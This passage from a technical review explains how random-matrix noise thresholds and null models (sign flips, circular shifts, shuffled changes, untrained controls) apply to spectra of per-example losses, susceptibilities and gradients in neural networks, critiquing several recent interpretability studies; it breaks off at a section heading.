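Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, leave each entry in place and multiply it by +1 or −1 at random. This breaks up shared patterns but preserves the size of every entry, so the noisy draws stay noisy and the null edge stays near 30. They proved that the method controls false positives even in small tables, and that it finds the right number of sufficiently strong patterns in large ones, even if every entry has a different noise variance.

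The guarantee for small tables requires noise that is symmetric around zero, because flipping the sign of skewed noise changes its distribution. Losses are often skewed, so the test would be only approximate for them. Strong patterns can still hide weaker ones, because sign flips preserve the strong patterns' variance, which raises the baseline.

### Splitting the data

Researchers can use shuffled tables to help decide whether a pattern exists. To check whether its eigenvector is reproducible, they can split the draws into two halves, run PCA on each, and compute the cosine between the two leading eigenvectors. In 1,000 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value.

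Even a real pattern gives a modest cosine in a small sample. For a group of 51 losses with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 and no common mode, each half has only 125 draws, so γ rises from 4 to 8 and the expected cosine is 0.26. That is well below 1 but far more than chance would give.

Splitting also raises the detection threshold, from 3 to 3.8 in this example. The group of 31 has a spike of 4, so its expected cosine falls to about 0.03, no better than chance. If a pattern was only just detectable in the full data, its failure to replicate in half the data is therefore weak evidence against it.

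No simple split of one training run's checkpoints reliably separates structure from noise. The set of odd-numbered checkpoints is nearly identical to the set of even-numbered ones, so noise replicates just as structure does. The first and second halves of training may contain different learning events, so real structure may fail to replicate. Splitting the examples instead doesn't help rule out a random walk, because the same waves over time appear in both halves. Only separate training runs provide independent checkpoints.

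### Shuffling checkpoints

The usual permutation test can't tell researchers whether a pattern found by PCA comes from a random walk. Shuffling destroys the correlation in time, so the test can only reject the hypothesis that checkpoints are independent, which nobody believed.

Suppose 1,000 losses follow independent random walks over 250 checkpoints. The table gives the first component's share of variance in the original data and in several kinds of null table.

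| Table | Share of the first component |
|---|---|
| Original random walks | about 61% |
| Each loss's checkpoints shuffled | about 1.3% |
| Each loss shifted in time by a random amount | about 30% |
| Each loss's phases randomised | about 30% |
| Each loss's changes shuffled, then added up again | about 61% |

Parallel analysis with ordinary shuffling would indicate six or seven patterns in this table, even though each loss varies independently of the others. Random sign flips would give much the same result, because they also destroy the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints.

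The next two methods are meant to preserve that correlation. A circular shift moves each loss's whole sequence by a random number of checkpoints and wraps the end around to the beginning. The other method cuts the sequence into blocks and shuffles them, which preserves the order within each block. The blocks must be much longer than the time over which the correlation fades, but there must also be enough of them to shuffle.

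Phase randomisation uses a Fourier transform to write each sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It keeps the size of each wave, gives it a random starting point, and adds the waves up again. The new sequence has the same balance of slow and fast fluctuations as the old one. The random starting points must differ between examples, because reusing them would preserve the correlations that the null is supposed to remove. The method also makes the values more nearly Gaussian, so it can hide the effect of heavy tails.

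Both methods suit a sampling chain that has become stationary. For a long chain with φ = 0.9, they would put the null edge near the correct value of 84. They fail for a random walk because they treat the sequence as a loop, while a random walk usually ends far from where it began. The first component loses half its share in the data they produce, so the original 61 percent again looks significant.

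The method in the last row of the table avoids this by shuffling the changes between checkpoints and adding them up again, starting from the original first value. For a random walk, this produces another random walk with the same steps in a different order, and the first component is no longer surprising. If the changes are correlated over a few checkpoints, the researcher can shuffle them in blocks.

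In real training, unlike in a random walk, most losses fall fastest near the start. Shuffling changes over the whole run would spread these early drops evenly, making the shared early fall look significant. To avoid this, the researcher can regress out the average loss first or shuffle changes only within shorter windows of training. Shuffling within windows keeps each loss's value at the start and end of every window, so patterns slower than a window remain in the null tables and the test cannot detect them. With windows of 50 checkpoints, the test could show that 100 tokens improved at the same checkpoint rather than at different times within the window, but it could not show that a slow improvement over 200 checkpoints came from one shared cause.

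## Solvable models of training in which signal separates from noise

Nobody knows exactly which patterns a real network has learned, so researchers cannot check any of these null tables against the truth. In a solvable model, they plant the pattern themselves and calculate the spectrum at every stage of training. Many of these models have a teacher, a fixed function that produces the target outputs, and a student, a network that learns to reproduce them.

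### Learning without an outlier

An early example, *The Dynamics of Learning* (Liao and Couillet, 2018), has no teacher. It trains a linear classifier on two classes of data, centred at μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction. The covariance matrix of the data has a Marchenko–Pastur bulk, plus an outlier if ‖μ‖² > √γ, the usual threshold for added variance. Gradient descent learns fastest along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. It later fits directions with small eigenvalues, which contain mostly noise, and the error on new data rises again. The predicted error curves closely matched simulations with 256 dimensions and 512 examples. They also matched results on handwritten 1s and 7s, after Liao and Couillet had added noise to the images and rescaled them to suit the model.

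The classifier's accuracy doesn't jump when ‖μ‖² crosses the threshold. With γ = 0.5 and ‖μ‖² = 0.5 there is no outlier, but the classifier can still reach about 69 percent accuracy because it is trained on labels, which PCA doesn't use. The lack of an outlier is therefore poor evidence that there is nothing to learn.

### An outlier that appears and then disappears

In that model the spectrum stays the same throughout training. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, calculated a spectrum that changes during training. Their student is a square matrix A that starts with random entries, and their teacher is the matrix θvvᵀ, a single pattern v with strength θ. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, with noise added, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Coeurdoux and colleagues study the eigenvalues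 of A + Aᵀ, which are easier to calculate than those of AAᵀ.

The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In the solvable version, a fraction α of the directions have size s = 1 and the rest have a smaller size, such as s = 0.1. After training time t, the student has learned a fraction f = 1 − exp(−s²t) of the teacher along each direction. A fraction 1 − f of the initial random weights remains, and the student has also fitted noise in proportion to f/s. With s = 0.1, the student learns the smaller directions 100 times more slowly than the larger ones but ends up with ten times as much noise along them, because fitting noisy targets with small inputs requires large weights.

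The noise in A + Aᵀ therefore has a different variance in each block of the matrix. If γ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, the variance of an entry linking directions i and j, multiplied by the number of dimensions, is

σᵢⱼ = (2 − fᵢ − fⱼ)² + γ(fᵢ²/sᵢ² + fⱼ²/sⱼ²).

Instead of one equation for the Stieltjes transform, there are now two, one for the fast directions (1) and one for the slow ones (2):

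1/g₁ = z − ασ₁₁g₁ − (1 − α)σ₁₂g₂

1/g₂ = z − ασ₁₂g₁ − (1 − α)σ₂₂g₂.

Solving them gives the bulk and its edge at any time. The teacher produces an outlier if θ exceeds θ_c, where

1/θ_c = ⟨fg⟩ + √(⟨g⟩⟨f²g⟩).

The angle brackets denote averages over all input directions, with g evaluated at the edge. The table gives the solution for s = 0.1 and γ = 1 when half the directions are slow.

| Training time | Bulk edge | Smallest θ that produces an outlier |
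|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | none |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 5.4 |
| very late | 22.8 | 6.6 |

The threshold first falls, as the fast directions reveal the teacher, and then rises, as the slow directions fit noise. A teacher with θ below 1.69 never produces an outlier. If θ is above about 6.6, an outlier appears and stays. Between these values, the outlier appears and later disappears. For θ = 3, it appears just before t = 1 and is gone by about t = 30. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that these three outcomes are the only ones possible. When all directions learn at the same speed, the threshold falls steadily and any outlier that appears stays.

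The student retains the pattern after the outlier disappears. The teacher's contribution to the weights never shrinks, but the noise around it grows until PCA can no longer detect it. The leading eigenvector is closest to v at some point while the outlier is visible, and Coeurdoux and colleagues call this point the optimal stopping time. They have not shown that the error on new data is also lowest then.

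With fewer training examples, the signal is visible for a shorter time and may never become visible. The lowest threshold during training rises from 1.69 with one example per input dimension to about 41 with one example per hundred dimensions. In the second case, 99 percent of the directions contain no data, so their initial random weights never decay.

In simulations with 500 dimensions, the bulk matched the predicted curve throughout training. The temporary outlier doesn't require exactly two speeds. When the sizes of the input directions followed a power law, teachers with θ = 2 and θ = 3 were again detectable only for a limited time, while one with θ = 10 remained detectable.

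### Why a fixed threshold misleads

Suppose a researcher calculates the edge from the initial random weights, which gives 4.0, and uses it throughout training. At t = 5, a teacher with θ = 2 produces an outlier near 3.5. This is above the current edge but below 4.0, so the researcher misses it. By t = 20, that outlier has disappeared and noise alone reaches 5.0, so the researcher mistakes the noise above 4.0 for structure.

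The edge can also move the other way. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, study WWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix of a linear student with γ outputs per input. The teacher is again a single pattern, this time of strength 1. With unlimited data and step size ε, a fraction q = (1 − ε)ᵗ of the initial weights remains after t steps. If the initial noise variance is σ², it has fallen to q²σ², while the teacher contributes (1 − q)². Their threshold condition simplifies to (1 − q)² > q²σ²√γ, so the outlier appears after

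t = −ln(1 + γ^(1/4)σ)/ln(1 − ε)

steps. For γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about six steps. The outlier then persists, because the noise keeps shrinking. The initial edge is 2.9, but the teacher's eigenvalue at the end of training is only 1. A researcher who kept using the initial edge would never detect the teacher, even though the student had learned it perfectly.

Park and colleagues checked the theory on students with 100 outputs and 200 inputs. After one update, the largest eigenvalue followed the edge for small step sizes and the predicted outlier for larger ones.

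A finite dataset makes the outlier harder to produce. Chance correlations among the inputs make the network learn faster in some directions than others, which changes the shape of the bulk. With as many examples as input dimensions, one update produces an outlier only for a narrow range of step sizes, because larger steps amplify the noise as well as the signal. Simulations with 12,800 outputs agreed with this prediction. The outlier appears and then disappears as the step size increases, rather than over time as in the model of Coeurdoux and colleagues.

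Park and colleagues also trained networks to predict people's ages from photographs. They had no known teacher to compare against, so they checked whether networks with different random seeds had learned the same leading directions. The well-trained networks had, but networks trained with a step size that was somewhat too large also shared a leading direction. In the latter networks, the leading directions largely matched the principal components of the photographs. Agreement between seeds is good evidence against chance, but the shared pattern may come from the inputs rather than the task.

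### When the learned pattern depends on the initial noise

The usual outlier formulas assume that the pattern is independent of the noise. In a deep network, gradients pass through the random initial weights, so the patterns that training adds depend on those weights. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) derived the spectrum of WᵀW for hidden layers, accounting for this dependence. They find outliers by solving det A(z) = 0 for z outside the bulk. The matrix A combines the Stieltjes transform of the initial bulk with the correlations between patterns added at different steps and the sensitivity of those patterns to the initial weights. This gives the first training step at which an outlier exists, rather than a threshold for signal strength. The predictions matched the largest eigenvalues in a nonlinear network with three hidden layers and the spectra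 of deep linear networks.

In this theory, a very wide network with few outputs keeps its initial Marchenko–Pastur bulk throughout training, so a fixed edge is correct. Lauditi and colleagues saw this in image classifiers with ten classes, at widths from 256 to 2,048. In a classifier trained on ImageNet and in small language models, however, the bulk itself changed shape. One of the language models had a width of 768 but about 50,000 possible output tokens, so training could alter every direction in the weight matrix. The eigenvalues beyond the initial edge then no longer correspond to a small number of learned patterns. Lauditi and colleagues offer a simple linear model of this case but have solved it only for the first training step.

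### Outliers in gradients before training

*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2025) covers the model closest to a table of per-example measurements. In it, a logistic regression learns to tell k Gaussian classes apart. The paper studies the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over examples, where ∇L is one example's gradient. This average is the uncentred gradient matrix that *Spectral Lens* uses.

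Suppose the classes are equally common, their means are at right angles and have length 1, and the noise variance is 1/R, so that R is the signal-to-noise ratio. If all parameters start at zero, the Hessian has outliers when

R > k√γ.

This is the same static threshold as before, because each class mean adds variance 1/k to noise of variance 1/R. With three classes and four examples per dimension, R must exceed 1.5.

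The gradient matrix has different thresholds for the same data. In the block of parameters for one class, gradients from that class's examples have twice the weight of gradients from the other examples. This has the same effect as draws with different scales, so the bulk is no longer a Marchenko–Pastur curve. Solving the equations of Ben Arous and colleagues for this case gives a threshold of about 0.9 for the class's own mean and 5.8 for the other two. Their simulations in 20,000 dimensions, with R set to 1, 2 and 20, also showed separate transitions to one outlier and then to three.

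All of these outliers exist before the first training step. They reflect the classes in the data, so finding them in a gradient matrix doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Random initial parameters can add further outliers to the Hessian, with eigenvectors that depend on those parameters and not on the classes.

An outlier's distance from the edge of the bulk may also be a poor guide to how closely its eigenvector matches the signal. In the standard spiked model, the eigenvector of an outlier that has only just emerged has almost no overlap with the signal. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (2025) finds that in some small teacher–student networks at initialisation, the overlap instead jumps to a substantial value as soon as the outlier emerges.

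Once training begins, the Hessian's three equal outliers split. One grows and turns towards the mean of the class in question, and the other two shrink, while the bulk at first stays still. If R is slightly below the threshold, an outlier can be absent at the start and emerge during training. The proofs cover matrices computed from data not used in training. Ben Arous and colleagues found that simulated spectra looked much the same when computed from the training examples, but they have no theorem for that case. Computing gradients on held-out examples avoids relying on this unproven case.

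### A null trained alongside the network

None of these thresholds applies directly to a large network. The calculations assume Gaussian data and a few planted patterns, and those that follow training for many steps mostly describe linear or extremely wide networks. Language models learn many patterns from text, usually with optimisers that rescale each parameter's updates, which the solvable models leave out.

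The nonlinear experiments of Coeurdoux and colleagues suggest a method that needs no formula. They trained each network with and without the teacher's signal, and counted an eigenvalue as an outlier only if it clearly exceeded the largest one from the signal-free runs at the same training time. This baseline therefore changes during training. In a two-layer network, outliers emerged in both layers at about t = 0.5 and had disappeared by t = 20.

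The same study also tested a small attention model with query, key and value weight matrices. The value matrix had a temporary outlier related to the teacher. The key matrix had outliers too, but their eigenvectors were no closer to the teacher than random directions are. These outliers passed a well-designed test even though they were not the planted pattern. Without a known teacher, it would have been easy to interpret them as something the model had learned about the task.

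The same approach could work for covariances of per-example losses, for which none of these models gives a threshold. Each loss depends on all the layers at once, so an outlier in one weight matrix does not necessarily produce one in the loss table. A researcher could train a second network on the same inputs with shuffled labels, record its losses at the same checkpoints or under the same perturbations, and compare the two spectra. However, memorising shuffled labels can itself produce many outliers, as Loftus found in weight matrices, so this baseline could be far too strict.

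## Measurements on networks: covariance of per-example losses

Published experiments on per-example losses usually state how many examples and draws they used, which is enough to calculate the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce. The loss kernel is the published measurement most similar to the running example of 1,000 losses under random perturbations.

### How the loss kernel is estimated

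Adam and colleagues start from the trained parameters w* and draw perturbed parameters w with probability proportional to

exp(−B L(w)) × exp(−κ‖w − w*‖²/2),

where L is the average training loss. The first factor makes settings with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps w close to w*. In the main image experiment B is 20 and κ is 4,000. In a direction where the loss is flat, the parameters then typically end up about 1/√κ, or 0.016, from their trained values.

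Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is essentially training with added noise. Each step is

w ← w − (ε/2)[Bĝ + κ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ,

where ĝ is the average gradient over a small random batch, ε is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. Several chains start at w*. After discarding the first steps of each chain, Adam and colleagues pool the draws from all chains, subtract each example's overall mean loss, and compute the covariances.

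The theoretical justification for the method is that if a network handled two tasks with entirely separate sets of weights, the probability above would be a product of two factors, one for each set. The losses on the two tasks would then be independent, with zero covariance. Adam and colleagues add that real networks may not separate their mechanisms so cleanly.

### The noise edge for 10,000 images

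The main experiment measured the losses of Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. It took 500 draws from each of 15 chains, or 7,500 in total, so γ, the ratio of images to draws, is 4/3. If the draws were independent and the losses on different images were unrelated, the correlation matrix would have at least 2,501 zero eigenvalues and an edge at 4.64. Chance would move the largest eigenvalue by less than about 0.01.

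Successive draws are correlated, however. Where the loss is flat, each step of the update rule keeps a fraction 1 − εκ/2 of the displacement from w*, and this fraction is 0.9 at the step size of 0.00005 used here. If the 500 draws are consecutive steps, a loss that varies linearly with displacement in these flat directions has a correlation of 0.9 from one draw to the next. This is probably towards the high end for this experiment, because the gradient pulls the parameters back faster in steeper directions and the correlation fades sooner.

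| | Independent draws | Correlation of 0.9 between successive draws |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk edge | 4.64 | 31.0 |
| Detection threshold for a true eigenvalue | 2.15 | 8.0 |
| Smallest detectable group with ρ = 0.01 | 117 images | about 700 images |
| Smallest detectable correlation in a group of ten | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The last row matters because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample contains about ten images from each. PCA would easily detect a broad category such as dogs, but it could miss a single breed. If the losses have a common mode, removing it lowers all the edges, as in finance.

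Using several chains can raise the edge too. The chains are independent, but a slow-moving chain may spend all 500 draws around its own average. Suppose differences between chains account for 10 percent of each loss's variance, independently for every image. With 15 chains, these differences alone would produce 14 eigenvalues near 69. Subtracting each chain's mean would remove these eigenvalues, but also any real pattern too slow to show up within a chain.

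A version of random sign flips would handle both problems. After centring the losses, the researcher multiplies each image's whole sequence of losses within a chain by a random sign, +1 or −1, drawn separately for every image and chain. This keeps the correlation between successive draws and the differences between chains, but breaks up patterns shared across images. Like ordinary sign flips, it works best when the noise is symmetric and there is no strong common mode.

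Adam and colleagues validated their kernels against known labels and checked that the estimates converged. They did not compare the kernels with this or any other random matrix null.

### Addition and division

Their first test used a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97, with separate vocabularies for the two tasks. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task. Covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. UMAP, a method that draws similar items close together in a two-dimensional plot, put addition and division in separate clusters. A third, much smaller cluster held the division problems with a dividend of zero, for which the answer is always zero.

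The 30 chains of 800 draws each give 24,000 draws, so γ is 0.42 and the ideal edge is 2.71. (The paper also mentions 30,000 draws, which may include the discarded steps and would put the edge at 2.49.) But the chains move very slowly. The step size and κ give a correlation of 0.997 between successive steps in flat directions. For unrelated losses with that correlation, the edge would be near 200.

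The two large clusters would pass even this test if the losses on their problems were moderately correlated. Five thousand problems whose losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 produce an eigenvalue of about 500. The small cluster could not pass, because only about 52 of the 5,000 division problems should have a dividend of zero, and their eigenvalue would be at most about 52 even if their losses were perfectly correlated.

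That is no reason to doubt the small cluster. Chance correlations between two problems would typically be only about 0.1, and someone who knows arithmetic could specify this group in advance. The variance of the group's summed loss would therefore be a much better test than the eigenvalues.

### Images and the WordNet hierarchy

For ImageNet, Adam and colleagues compared the kernel with WordNet, a hierarchy of words in which a terrier is a dog and a dog is an animal. They took each image's 30 nearest neighbours, the images whose losses correlated most strongly with its own, and left out pairs with the same label. They divided the probability that an image and its neighbour shared a WordNet category by the probability for two images picked at random. This ratio was above 1, especially for categories at intermediate levels of the hierarchy.

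An image with no real relatives would still have 30 nearest neighbours. If successive draws have a correlation of 0.9, chance alone would give those neighbours correlations of about 0.10 to 0.14. But they would be random images, so their ratio would be 1. The WordNet result is therefore good evidence that the kernel as a whole contains more than noise. It does not show which neighbours of a particular image are real, so interpreting individual neighbours also requires the chance correlations.

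The convergence check is weaker evidence. Adam and colleagues measured how similar the kernel was to its final version as draws accumulated, using a score that is essentially the cosine of the angle between two matrices. The final kernel includes all the earlier draws, so the score must reach 1. For 10,000 unrelated losses and 7,500 independent draws, it would be 0.80 after half the draws. Comparing two kernels from separate chains, each with half the draws, would be more informative. For unrelated losses, that score would be only 0.27, which comes from the diagonal entries because they are 1 in both kernels.

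The kernel also depends on κ. With a small κ, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours. With a larger κ, they were more likely to share its WordNet category. Kernels computed with different large values of κ were almost the same. If those runs used different random noise, their agreement is better evidence against sampling error than the convergence curve is. But you can't tell from a single kernel that a different κ would have grouped the images by colour.

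### Wrong labels

In another experiment, they gave 1,000 of the training images random wrong labels before training Inception-v1. The network had to memorise these images, and their losses were more sensitive to perturbations, with an average variance of 2.14 compared with 1.11 for the other images. Ranking images by this variance put a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one about 96 percent of the time.

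This result uses the diagonal of the kernel, so the Marchenko–Pastur edge does not apply. The mislabelled images were chosen at random, which already provides a good null. If wrong labels made no difference, the average variance of these images would be close to that of the other images.

### Structure in an untrained network

Adam and colleagues also warn of a problem that no noise threshold would address. After running the sampler for ten steps on an untrained model, they could perfectly recover the labels of its inputs.

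The network's last layer has a separate set of weights for each label, so random changes to the weights for "goldfish" raise or lower the score for that label on every image. The losses of all images labelled "goldfish" then move together, whether or not the network can recognise a goldfish. This happens in trained networks too, and at some sampler settings it can dominate the correlations. Adam and colleagues therefore prevent images with the same label from counting as neighbours in their UMAP plots.

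Suppose the sample has ten images for each of 1,000 labels, the losses within each label are perfectly correlated, and different labels are independent. With 7,500 independent draws, the correlation matrix would have 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues between about 4.0 and 18.6, almost all of them above the noise edge of 4.64. These eigenvalues would reflect real correlations and would survive sign flips, new chains and new random seeds, even though the network had not learned this structure.

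Researchers can test for this with an untrained control, a network with the same architecture and random parameters. They would record its losses on the same inputs and labels, with the same number of chains and draws. Using the entries of an eigenvector from the trained network as weights, they would then measure the variance of the weighted sum of the untrained network's standardised losses. If this variance is also large, training is not needed to explain the pattern. If it is near 1, the pattern probably depends on training.

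A random network is not near a minimum of the loss, so the sampler's gradient term would start to train it. A smaller B avoids this, and the researcher can adjust the size of the perturbations until the losses fluctuate about as much as in the trained network. Freezing the last layer in both networks would remove the most obvious source of label structure, but not others, such as random filters that respond to colour.

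Adam and colleagues come close to such a control by following the kernel through training. With same-label neighbours excluded, the UMAP plot at initialisation had almost no structure apart from a few unexplained outliers. By step 710 it roughly separated animals from objects, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and finer groups appeared by step 3,290. This supports the view that the network learned the categories. The colour groups found with a small κ would need their own comparison with an untrained network.

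### Bayesian influence functions

The same covariances can help trace a model's behaviour to its training data. In Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, the question is how the loss on one example would change if a training example counted slightly more. Under a distribution of perturbed parameters like the one above, the answer is

influence = −Cov(loss on the training example, loss on the other example).

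The minus sign appears because giving an example more weight favours parameters with a lower loss on it. If another example's loss usually falls with that loss, the extra weight lowers both.

Kreer and colleagues use SGLD and pool the chains in the same way. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, they find strong correlations between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between "3" and "three". They say the main sources of error are the finite number of draws and imperfect sampling.

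People usually look for the few training examples with the greatest influence on a query example, so eigenvalues matter less here. The null must account for that search. With an effective sample size of 1,000 independent draws and a million unrelated training tokens, the largest correlation would be about 0.15 by chance. A suitable null would pair the training losses from one chain with the query example's losses from a different chain. This would keep each sequence's correlation in time, but the two sequences would no longer come from the same perturbations.

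For their main quantitative evidence, Kreer and colleagues changed the training data, retrained models, and checked whether the influence scores predicted the results. They report that their method matches the best classical ones. This directly tests whether the scores are useful, but it doesn't validate the pairs of words that a reader picks out afterwards.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility links the loss on one token to a particular part of a network, usually an attention head, which is a unit that moves information between positions in a text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it as

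χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the average loss, and φ is the increase in L when only that head's weights change. Each token gets one susceptibility per head. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value that it works against it.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracks these values through training in the same small transformer, which has two layers of eight heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then studies Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters.

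| Study | Table | Patterns interpreted | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 20,000 tokens per dataset × 8 heads, for each layer | first three components | four training runs, ten samples of tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, *Embryology* | 260,000 tokens × 16 heads | first two components and shapes in a UMAP plot | four training runs, ten samples of tokens |
| Gordon and colleagues | 780,000 tokens × the model's attention heads | 510 clusters | the same clusters in larger models |

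None of the three studies used a random matrix null, and the obvious one would have set too low a threshold. Treating the 260,000 tokens in *Embryology* as independent measurements of 16 heads puts the upper edge of the noise spectrum only 1.6 percent above the average noise eigenvalue. The first six components account for 95.19, 2.62, 0.58, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.22 percent of the variance. If the researcher removes them one at a time, each is at least twice the average of those that remain, so all six exceed the edge.

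The tokens share their sampling errors because every token uses the same draws. Baker and colleagues estimated each head's susceptibilities from four chains of 100 draws. Their sampler settings imply a correlation of 0.85 between successive draws in flat directions, so the 400 draws carry about as much information about a covariance as 64 independent ones. If a head's φ happens to be high in the draws where the losses on rare words are high, the error affects all rare words, and adding more tokens doesn't average it out.

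Comparing the ten samples of tokens therefore tests only whether the choice of tokens matters. Baker and colleagues found that the components changed little between samples, but errors from sampling the parameters could be equally stable if the parameter draws stayed the same. Separate training runs are a much better test, because both the network and the draws are new.

#### The first component and the induction circuit

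In *Structural Inference*, the first component accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. All the heads had similar weights in it. Across tokens, the component separated the beginnings of words from their endings, so Baker and colleagues linked it to the model's ability to divide text into words.

The size of this component is hard to interpret because the estimator is biased towards a uniform pattern. The covariance is the average of a product minus a product of averages. Baker and colleagues take most of these averages from draws in which only one head changes, but they take the average of ℓ − L from draws in which the whole network changes and use the same values for every head. Any difference between the two kinds of draws therefore adds a similar pattern across tokens to all the heads.

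*Embryology* reports that the first component's share was already 98.8 percent after 900 of about 50,000 training steps, when the plot showed little separation between kinds of token. A large share is therefore not a measure of how much the model has learned.

The evidence for the second component is much better. Earlier work had identified the model's induction circuit by other methods. This circuit is a group of heads that lets the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text. Baker and colleagues found that the second component gave positive weights to the heads in the circuit and negative weights to the others. The circuit also appeared in this component in the other three training runs, although different heads performed the task. A random division of eight heads into two groups would match a given division about once in 127 attempts. The match occurred in both layers and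 recurred across training runs, so chance is a poor explanation.

The third component has positive weights on heads that help match brackets, but Baker and colleagues call this connection less clear. In the combined table, Wang and colleagues saw no strong reason to prefer the third component to the fourth, fifth or sixth.

A null for these tables should preserve how token losses vary together but remove their connection with the head. To build one, the researcher could pair each head's φ from one chain with all the token losses from another, recompute the susceptibilities, and run PCA again. If the estimator produces a uniform component by itself, that component would also appear in the null tables.

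#### Shapes and clusters

Wang and colleagues also found a group of spacing tokens that formed a fin on the UMAP plot. Tokens further along the fin came after longer runs of spaces, which suggests that the model counts spaces. Because UMAP can create false clusters, they varied its settings widely and kept only the features that appeared every time. The fin was present in all four training runs, but it separated from the main body during training in only two, so the evidence for how it develops is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

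Changing the UMAP settings can't reveal an error in the susceptibilities, since every plot uses the same table. The repeated training runs help detect such errors. Researchers would also need an untrained control to check that the model learned to count spaces, because even random attention heads may respond differently to one space than to a hundred.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon and colleagues removed the uniform component before looking for clusters. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few connections to tokens outside the group. The resulting clusters often reflected a token's role. For example, slashes in fractions, dates and file paths ended up in different clusters.

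The study compares the conductance of these clusters with that of random sets of tokens. Conductance is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead outside it. Random sets have a conductance of about 1, while the clusters stayed well below that in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The study did not use the larger models to choose the clusters, so the low conductance in those models is good evidence that the clusters are not sampling errors in Pythia-14M.

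Random sets are a weak comparison for learned structure. Many clusters contain only one token, such as an opening bracket, and its occurrences could have similar susceptibilities in any network with that vocabulary. It would be better to compare the clusters with sets of the same token from the same datasets, and to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained Pythia model. The separate clusters for different uses of a slash are harder to explain by token identity alone, although the text around the slash also differs.

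About half of the clusters (259 of 510) matched a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this match rate. It would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for sets of tokens that resemble the clusters in size and content but don't come from any cluster.

### Clustering loss changes during training

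*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* looks for groups of tokens that improve together between checkpoints. Predicting two tokens may require one shared skill along with other skills that differ, so their total losses can change differently during training. The paper's method, projection oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), splits each loss into contributions from different directions in parameter space.

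At each of a series of checkpoints, POLCA finds directions in which the average loss curves most sharply and adds them to its list, keeping all the directions at right angles. For one token and one direction b, the change in loss between checkpoints is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives a curve for each token and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves, separately for each direction, and can leave some tokens ungrouped.

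The June 2025 version of *Hidden Breakthroughs* tests this on a transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. It follows 5,000 output tokens every 20 training steps and uses 50 directions. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but tokens involving a carry made up at most 51.4 percent of any cluster. With POLCA, they made up 90.3 percent of one cluster. Sampling noise would not produce such a high share in a cluster of reasonable size, so POLCA probably recovers something about carrying.

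The ordinary curves show that the decomposition adds information, but they are not a null model for simultaneous learning. The parameters move the same distance along b for every token, so a large move changes many curves together even if the tokens have nothing in common except a slope along b. The timing of a shared drop is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that tokens belong together. Most of that information is in their slopes.

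Filtering makes the curves look more like learning. The analysis discards directions in which the average curve doesn't fall, then individual tokens whose curves rise. If the curves were random walks with no trend, keeping only those that ended lower than they started would leave about half of them, and their average would still fall by 0.8 standard deviations of the endpoints.

The paper defines a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and calls a group's breakthrough hidden if, on average, it comes after the ordinary loss has flattened. Every curve has such a point, including a random walk. In a random walk with steady noise, that point is equally likely to fall anywhere in training, so the average for a large group would be near the middle. If the ordinary loss flattened before then, a group of pure-noise curves would count as having a hidden breakthrough.

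A suitable null would keep the network's movements and change only the slopes. The researcher could shuffle each token's slopes in blocks within short windows of training, then rebuild the curves. Applying the same filters and clustering to these curves would show how many apparent breakthroughs the method produces without shared learning. Repeating the original analysis with other training seeds would test whether the same tokens group together. The directions need not match across seeds, since another network may learn to carry by changing different weights.

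## Measurements on networks: gradients and parameter updates

Researchers have compared gradients with the Marchenko–Pastur law for longer than they have compared losses with it. In 2017 Sagun and colleagues pointed out that one part of the loss's curvature matrix has the form of a sample covariance matrix of gradients, so its spectrum should have a bulk and outliers. In their experiments, adding parameters mainly changed the bulk, while changing the data changed the outliers. Between 2018 and 2020 Papyan traced the outliers to the average gradient of each image class. The rest of the spectrum did not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the law's edge would have been a poor threshold for separating outliers from the bulk.

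### The mean gradient as an outlier

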